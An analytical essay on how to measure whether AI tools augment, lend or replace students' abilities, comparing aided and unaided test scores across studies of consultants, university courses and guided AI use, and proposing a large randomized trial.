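To tell whether AI adds to students' ability or replaces it, we need three scores:

- **N** is the unaided score of students who learned without AI.
- **A** is the aided score of students who learn with AI, while they still have it.
- **L** is the unaided score of those same students after they lose the AI.

Suppose that N is 60 and A is 85 on a statistics exam. What the AI did for the students then depends on L.

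| L | Compared with N | Compared with A | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 8 higher | 17 lower | Augmentation |
| 60 | The same | 25 lower | Borrowed ability |
| 48 | 12 lower | 37 lower | Substitution |

Borrowed ability means that a student does better work with AI, but without it she can do exactly as much as if she had never used it.

In all three cases, students do much better with AI than other students do without it, and their scores drop when they no longer have it. So we have to compare L with N to tell whether AI harmed their learning. Neither impressive aided work nor a later drop in scores can show that it did.

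Testing the AI users before and after a course isn't enough either, because it doesn't show how much they would have learned without AI. Suppose everyone would have scored 40 at the start. In the substitution case, the AI users rise to 48, and a researcher who tested only them would report a gain of 8 points without knowing that they would have gained 20 without AI.

N and L have to come from different students, because nobody can learn the same material for the first time twice. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average. The groups also have to be large, since a small study will often show no clear difference between L and N even when there is one.

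### Consultants in an exoskeleton

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report what looks like ability borrowed from AI. In spring 2024, they gave consultants at the Boston Consulting Group data science tasks outside their usual skills, such as writing Python code to clean and combine two datasets. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics. Some, chosen at random, got GPT-4 and brief training in using it. The others got training in using Google and question-and-answer sites for programmers. The main analysis covers the 487 people who completed two tasks of up to 90 minutes each.

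GPT-4 gave wrong answers to these tasks on its own, so the consultants had to contribute something. Consultants with GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 points higher on prediction than those without it. In coding, they came within 14 points of a group of professional data scientists who worked without AI, while the other consultants were 63 points behind.

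Afterwards, without ChatGPT, both groups answered five questions, such as how likely a coin is to land heads three times in a row. The consultants who had used AI did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it.

Their abstract also claims that people retained "little to no knowledge" without the AI. The experiment doesn't show that, because both groups worked on the tasks and may have learned the same amount from them. The five questions were also a poor measure of L, because they covered general points of statistics and coding. Another coding task without AI would have been a better test. And the researchers only told people not to use ChatGPT, so some may have used it anyway.

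*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among students in a course on mathematical proofs. The researchers randomly gave 75 students early access to an AI support system and had 78 others wait. While they waited, the students with access scored 2.56 points higher on homework, after adjustment for earlier homework. On a midterm without AI, the students with access averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With groups this small, though, the comparison could have missed a real gain or loss of a few points.

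### Why reviews, surveys and usage logs can't settle it

Much of the optimistic evidence does not separate A from L. Deng and colleagues' review found that ChatGPT raised students' performance by an average of 0.7 SD. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, object that this gain probably reflects immediate success on the task rather than learning. *The Wrong Test* points out that only nine of the 51 studies behind the estimate clearly kept ChatGPT out of the assessment.

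Suppose the other 42 studies all let students use AI on the test, and that AI raised scores by 0.85 SD when students could use it and not at all when they couldn't. The average over all 51 studies would then be 42 × 0.85 / 51 = 0.7 SD, which is what Deng and colleagues found, even though nobody had learned anything extra. Real learning could also produce an average of 0.7 SD, so we can't tell from the average which happened. In the 14 experiments that Contractor and Reyes combined, all of which tested students without AI, the average gain was only 0.19 SD.

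Surveys have a different problem, because they record only what students do and believe. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) surveyed students at Middlebury College in the winter of 2024–25. About 83% used AI during the semester, and 68.5% believed it improved their understanding of course material. They may be right, but students are poor judges of this. In the Middlebury experiment, those who had studied without AI greatly overestimated how much it would have helped them. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) also found that students with access to AI overestimated how much they had learned.

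Adding grades to a survey wouldn't be enough to tell augmentation from substitution. At Middlebury, students with below-median first-year grades were more likely to use AI at least a few times a month (69%, compared with 54% of the others). Regular users would therefore probably have worse exam results than other students even if AI had no effect on them.

Usage logs cover far more people, but they don't record L. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that logs mainly show people using skills, while the open question is whether students are still forming them. In Anthropic's public data, AI use is heaviest in occupations that usually require a degree, so many of the people in the logs may already know their subject. None of the sources Fan reviewed recorded how much users knew. An expert and a beginner who both ask for a regression analysis look alike in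 such data, although only the expert may be able to judge the result.

Logs don't always show the process level reliably, either. Fan tried to sort 2,644 descriptions of job tasks into Bloom's levels by their first verb, then had two people label 100 of them from the full text. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between the two people was 0.80, but agreement between their labels and those from the verb method was only 0.49.

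Some datasets link logs to grades. Fan reanalyzed one that covers 181 university students. The students scored substantially higher on assignments where they had access to AI than on supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, so Fan doesn't attribute the gap to AI.

### A gap without a comparison group

Tran (2026), in *AI-Assisted Learning and the Illusion of Competence*, measured the gap between the quality of students' work and their knowledge of it among 1,498 students in 38 classes at a Vietnamese public university. The students prepared reports and slides outside class, and nearly all of them used AI. Tran then tested their knowledge of their own assignments without phones or computers. In oral questioning, students had to explain, for example, which theory they used and why they ordered the argument as they did. In a written check,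 they had about ten minutes to reconstruct the assignment from memory.

The Vietnamese students averaged 7.62 out of 10 on the assignments and 5.55 on the knowledge checks, so a teacher who grades only the assignment could overestimate what they know. But there are no scores from similar students who never used AI. If those students had scored 5 on the same checks, the gap would be compatible with augmentation. If they had scored 6.5, AI would have lowered the Vietnamese students' scores on the checks by about a point.

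A gap is likely even without AI. Students have always forgotten parts of their own reports, and in group work a teammate may have written the section the teacher asks about. Tran found larger gaps for group assignments. Reconstructing a report from memory in ten minutes may also be harder than getting a good grade for one written over days with sources at hand.

Tran had too few non-users for a comparison, so he compared students by the kind of access they reported.

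| Access to AI | Students | Assignments | Knowledge checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid subscription | 689 | 7.82 | 5.62 | 2.20 |
| Free tools | 554 | 7.49 | 5.71 | 1.78 |
| Occasional use | 255 | 7.31 | 5.61 | 1.70 |

Students who paid for AI had the largest gap between the quality of their assignments and their knowledge, mostly because their assignments were better. They knew about as much as the other students. This looks more like augmentation than substitution, but students chose whether to pay, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

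I would not rely much on the exact numbers. All three groups average above 5.6 on the knowledge checks, and together they include every student, so the overall average can't be 5.55. Tran also taught the students and was the only person grading the assignments and the checks.

The checks are still useful in a classroom. A teacher who asks a student to explain her own regression finds out whether she can, even if nobody knows what she would have learned without AI.

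### A study that could decide

Suppose a university randomly assigns half of its first-year statistics students to do their weekly assignments with an AI. The other half do the same assignments as students did before, with a textbook, a search engine and their classmates. Everyone gets the same lectures and decides how long to work. Fixing the study time would hide any harm from finishing early, which seems to have been important in the Chinese records that Strömberg and colleagues analyzed.

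At the end of the course, and again some months later, everyone takes supervised tests without AI.

| What the test measures | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | State what a p-value is |
| Conceptual knowledge | Explain why leaving out last year's grade changes the estimated effect of tutoring |
| Procedural knowledge | Choose and carry out a suitable test for the scores of 15 students before and after a course |
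| Higher-order work | Analyze a new dataset and defend the conclusion |
| Checking | Judge ten AI-written analyses, five of which contain a seeded error |
| Transfer | Find the omitted variable in a medical study, after a course that used only examples from education |

The three types of knowledge need separate scores because a single total can hide a gain in one and a loss in another. *AI Meets the Classroom* describes such a trade-off. Asking an AI for solutions speeds students up, so they cover more material, but they understand it less well.

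The checking test must include correct analyses as well as flawed ones, and the transfer problem must be new. A trial in UK classrooms measured transfer by whether students got the first question of the next unit right. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 66.2% did after help from an AI whose messages human tutors had checked, compared with 60.7% after help from human tutors alone. The trial compared the AI with human tutors and prewritten hints, so it can't show how students would have done without tutoring.

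The delay before testing matters because losses may grow or fade after a course ends. Clerc and colleagues, who tested students two days after their workshop, warn against treating the results as evidence of lasting learning. Ordinary courses allow longer delays. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a trial in an introductory computer science course that randomly assigned students to different lessons on using AI. About six weeks later, the students answered a test question on paper in a supervised final exam.

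Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern for the AI group, compared with the students who worked without AI.

| Hypothesis | Assignments done with AI | Knowledge tests | Higher-order work and transfer | Seeded errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Usually better | Higher | Better | More |
| Borrowed ability | Better | The same | The same | As many |
| Substitution | Better | Lower | Worse | Fewer |

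AI may well augment one kind of knowledge while substituting for another. For example, if AI ran the regressions while students argued about what the results meant, the students might gain conceptual knowledge but lose some procedural knowledge.

The study would also test whether students check poorly because they lack knowledge. If the AI group knew less but found just as many errors, checking would depend less on knowledge than step 4 of the argument claims. If the AI group knew as much as the others but found fewer errors, using AI had probably made them too trusting.

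The hardest part would be keeping the second group away from AI. Suppose 90% of the AI group uses it, but so does 40% of the second group. The groups then differ in AI use by only 50 percentage points, so a true loss of 0.20 SD would appear as a loss of about 0.10 SD. A study that ignored this would underestimate AI's effect, whether harmful or helpful.

Detecting small effects also takes many students. A study needs about 400 students per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD, and about 1,600 per group for 0.1 SD. Studies that randomize whole classes instead of individual students can need several times as many. Fan likewise recommends planning for thousands of students.

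*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) probably comes closest to telling augmentation from substitution. The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters, and the researchers encouraged instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their own students most. Students learned more, as measured by supervised in-person exams. This is strong evidence that AI can augment learning, although in the Maryland trial, classes with an AI tutor got lower grades.

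But the trial tested AI that instructors had designed for their own classes, so its results may not apply to students using an ordinary chatbot at home. Because instructors could design different tools, it is also hard to say which features helped. Some of the benefit may have come from instructors thinking harder about their teaching.

### Assigning a way of using the same AI

Comparing students with and without AI averages over all the ways they use it. Researchers can find out more by giving everyone the same AI and randomly assigning how they use it. Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments of this kind. One is by Bastani and colleagues, and the others are by Bassner and colleagues, Franco and colleagues, Gallegos, Hou and colleagues, and Kreijkes and colleagues (all 2026). The table shows how much better students did on later unaided tests if researchers had steered them toward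 doing more of the thinking.

| Experiment | Steered group | Comparison group | Difference in unaided scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Followed a structured sequence of prompts | Used the AI without guidance | 0.78 SD |
| Gallegos | Got written guidance | Got no guidance | 0.22 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues | Got hints | Could get answers | 0.18 SD |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Had to take notes while using a chatbot | Only used the chatbot | 0.13 to 0.14 SD |
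| Bassner and colleagues | Used a tutor that withheld full solutions | Used ChatGPT | No clear difference |
| Franco and colleagues | Got written guidance | Got no guidance | No gain |

Four of the six found a benefit, which is good evidence that how students use AI can change how much they learn. It isn't yet evidence of augmentation, because each benefit is a difference between two values of L, not between L and N. The Turkish students who got hints did better than those who could get answers, but no better than students without AI. In the earlier example, that would mean hints raised L from 48 to about 60, not to 68.

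Hou and colleagues asked 95 undergraduates with no background in construction to review material on construction engineering. Some had only the lecture slides, some also had an AI, and some had the AI and a structured guide to prompting it. Students with guided AI scored 0.86 SD higher than those with only the slides, and students with unguided AI scored 0.09 SD higher. The same AI seems to have augmented learning in the guided group and done almost nothing in the unguided one. But if the groups were about equal in size, each had only about 32 students, and the margin of error is roughly 0.5 SD.

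In the experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues, secondary school students studied texts and took reading comprehension tests three days later. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) notes that students who took notes, with or without a chatbot, did better than those who only asked the chatbot questions. The notes may therefore have produced all of the benefit. This comparison doesn't show whether students who used only the chatbot would also have done worse than students who only read the text.

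The two exceptions show that changing how students use AI doesn't always change what they learn. Franco and colleagues had 572 students at the University of Nottingham study Esperanto, with a 15-minute lesson and about 20 minutes of practice. Written advice on using ChatGPT for learning made students paste fewer questions into it but didn't raise their exam scores. Neither AI group differed clearly from students without AI. Both AI groups attempted fewer practice questions, which may have offset any gain from ChatGPT's explanations.

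In the Munich programming experiment by Bassner and colleagues, both AI groups did better work than the group without AI but learned no more. Only the tutor that gave hints raised students' intrinsic motivation. The Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) warns that unrestricted AI is a "comfort trap" that hides "less learning". But the ChatGPT users learned about as much as everyone else, so the results don't support the claim of less learning and fit borrowed ability better.

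One reason for such mixed results may be that researchers can assign a tool or an instruction but can't control whether students think. As Fan points out, one student can use hints passively while another carefully verifies a full answer. Small features of a tool can also affect how students use it. In *AI Meets the Classroom*, students who could copy and paste asked the AI for solutions much more often, but didn't ask for more or fewer explanations.

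Fan proposes randomly assigning students to get answers, hints, feedback on their attempts or an evaluation of those attempts from AI. Chat logs would then show whether the student or the AI did the planning, writing and checking, and researchers would link the logs, with students' consent, to later tests taken without AI. The results would be evidence of harm if students who left more of the work to AI retained less, if the loss grew with the amount they left to it, and if the experiment agreed with data from several universities. Fan thinks the effects will most likely differ by task, by expertise and by how students divide the work with the AI.

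### Whether students should take tests with AI

Most of these students will have AI at work, so testing them without it can seem as artificial as testing an accountant without a spreadsheet. One might say that even if their conceptual knowledge is weak, what matters is how well they do with the tools they will use.

Bransford and Schwartz had already argued in 1999 for tests that let students use resources. *The Wrong Test* describes how they asked fifth-graders and college students to write a plan for saving bald eagles. Neither group wrote an adequate plan, so by an ordinary test neither had learned anything useful. But when asked what they would want to find out, the fifth-graders asked things like how big eagles are, while the college students asked about ecosystems and which specialists a plan would need. The college students' education had prepared them to learn about the problem, but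 the test missed this because they had to solve it without resources.

An aided test is the right measure when the question is how good the work will be, the AI will always be available for that work, and the test realistically reflects what happens when the AI is wrong. An employer choosing someone to produce weekly sales reports may care about little besides the quality of the reports. Aided tests can also measure skills that AI doesn't supply. In *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, Renda describes an experiment with 1,053 students in which ChatGPT made their work better and more coherent but didn't make their ideas more diverse, whereas training in causal thinking did.

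We can't learn anything about a student from a test she takes with AI unless we also know what the AI scores alone. Suppose she gets 85 with AI. If the AI gets 70 by itself, she has added a lot. If it gets 85, she may have added nothing, and if it gets 90, she has made its work worse. The consultants' tasks were informative partly because GPT-4 couldn't solve them alone. Such tasks are harder to write for the AI systems of late 2026, and a score from this year may be a poor guide to how the same student will compare with next year's AI.

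A test taken with AI can't show whether AI has changed the student. Two students who both score 85 with AI might score 68 and 48 without it. If the AI is reliable and the task is routine, this difference may never matter. It matters if the AI makes an error, or a tester plants one, that only the first student knows enough to notice. It also matters in a course meant to prepare students for the next one. Someone who regards the AI as part of the student's mind can accept all of this, because the second student's mind, even with the AI included, would still make more mistakes.

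Researchers could also follow Bransford and Schwartz and test how well students learn with AI. After the statistics course, they could give both groups the same AI and an afternoon to learn a method that neither has seen, then test everyone without the AI. The group that had used AI earlier would learn more if that experience had taught them to ask better questions, and less if it had left them without the concepts they needed to follow the AI's explanations.

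Wiles and colleagues found large gains when consultants used AI, but they don't conclude that the consultants could replace data scientists. They suggest that a team of less technical people working with AI may need someone who understands data science deeply to evaluate its work. To choose that person, a firm would have to know what candidates understand without AI.
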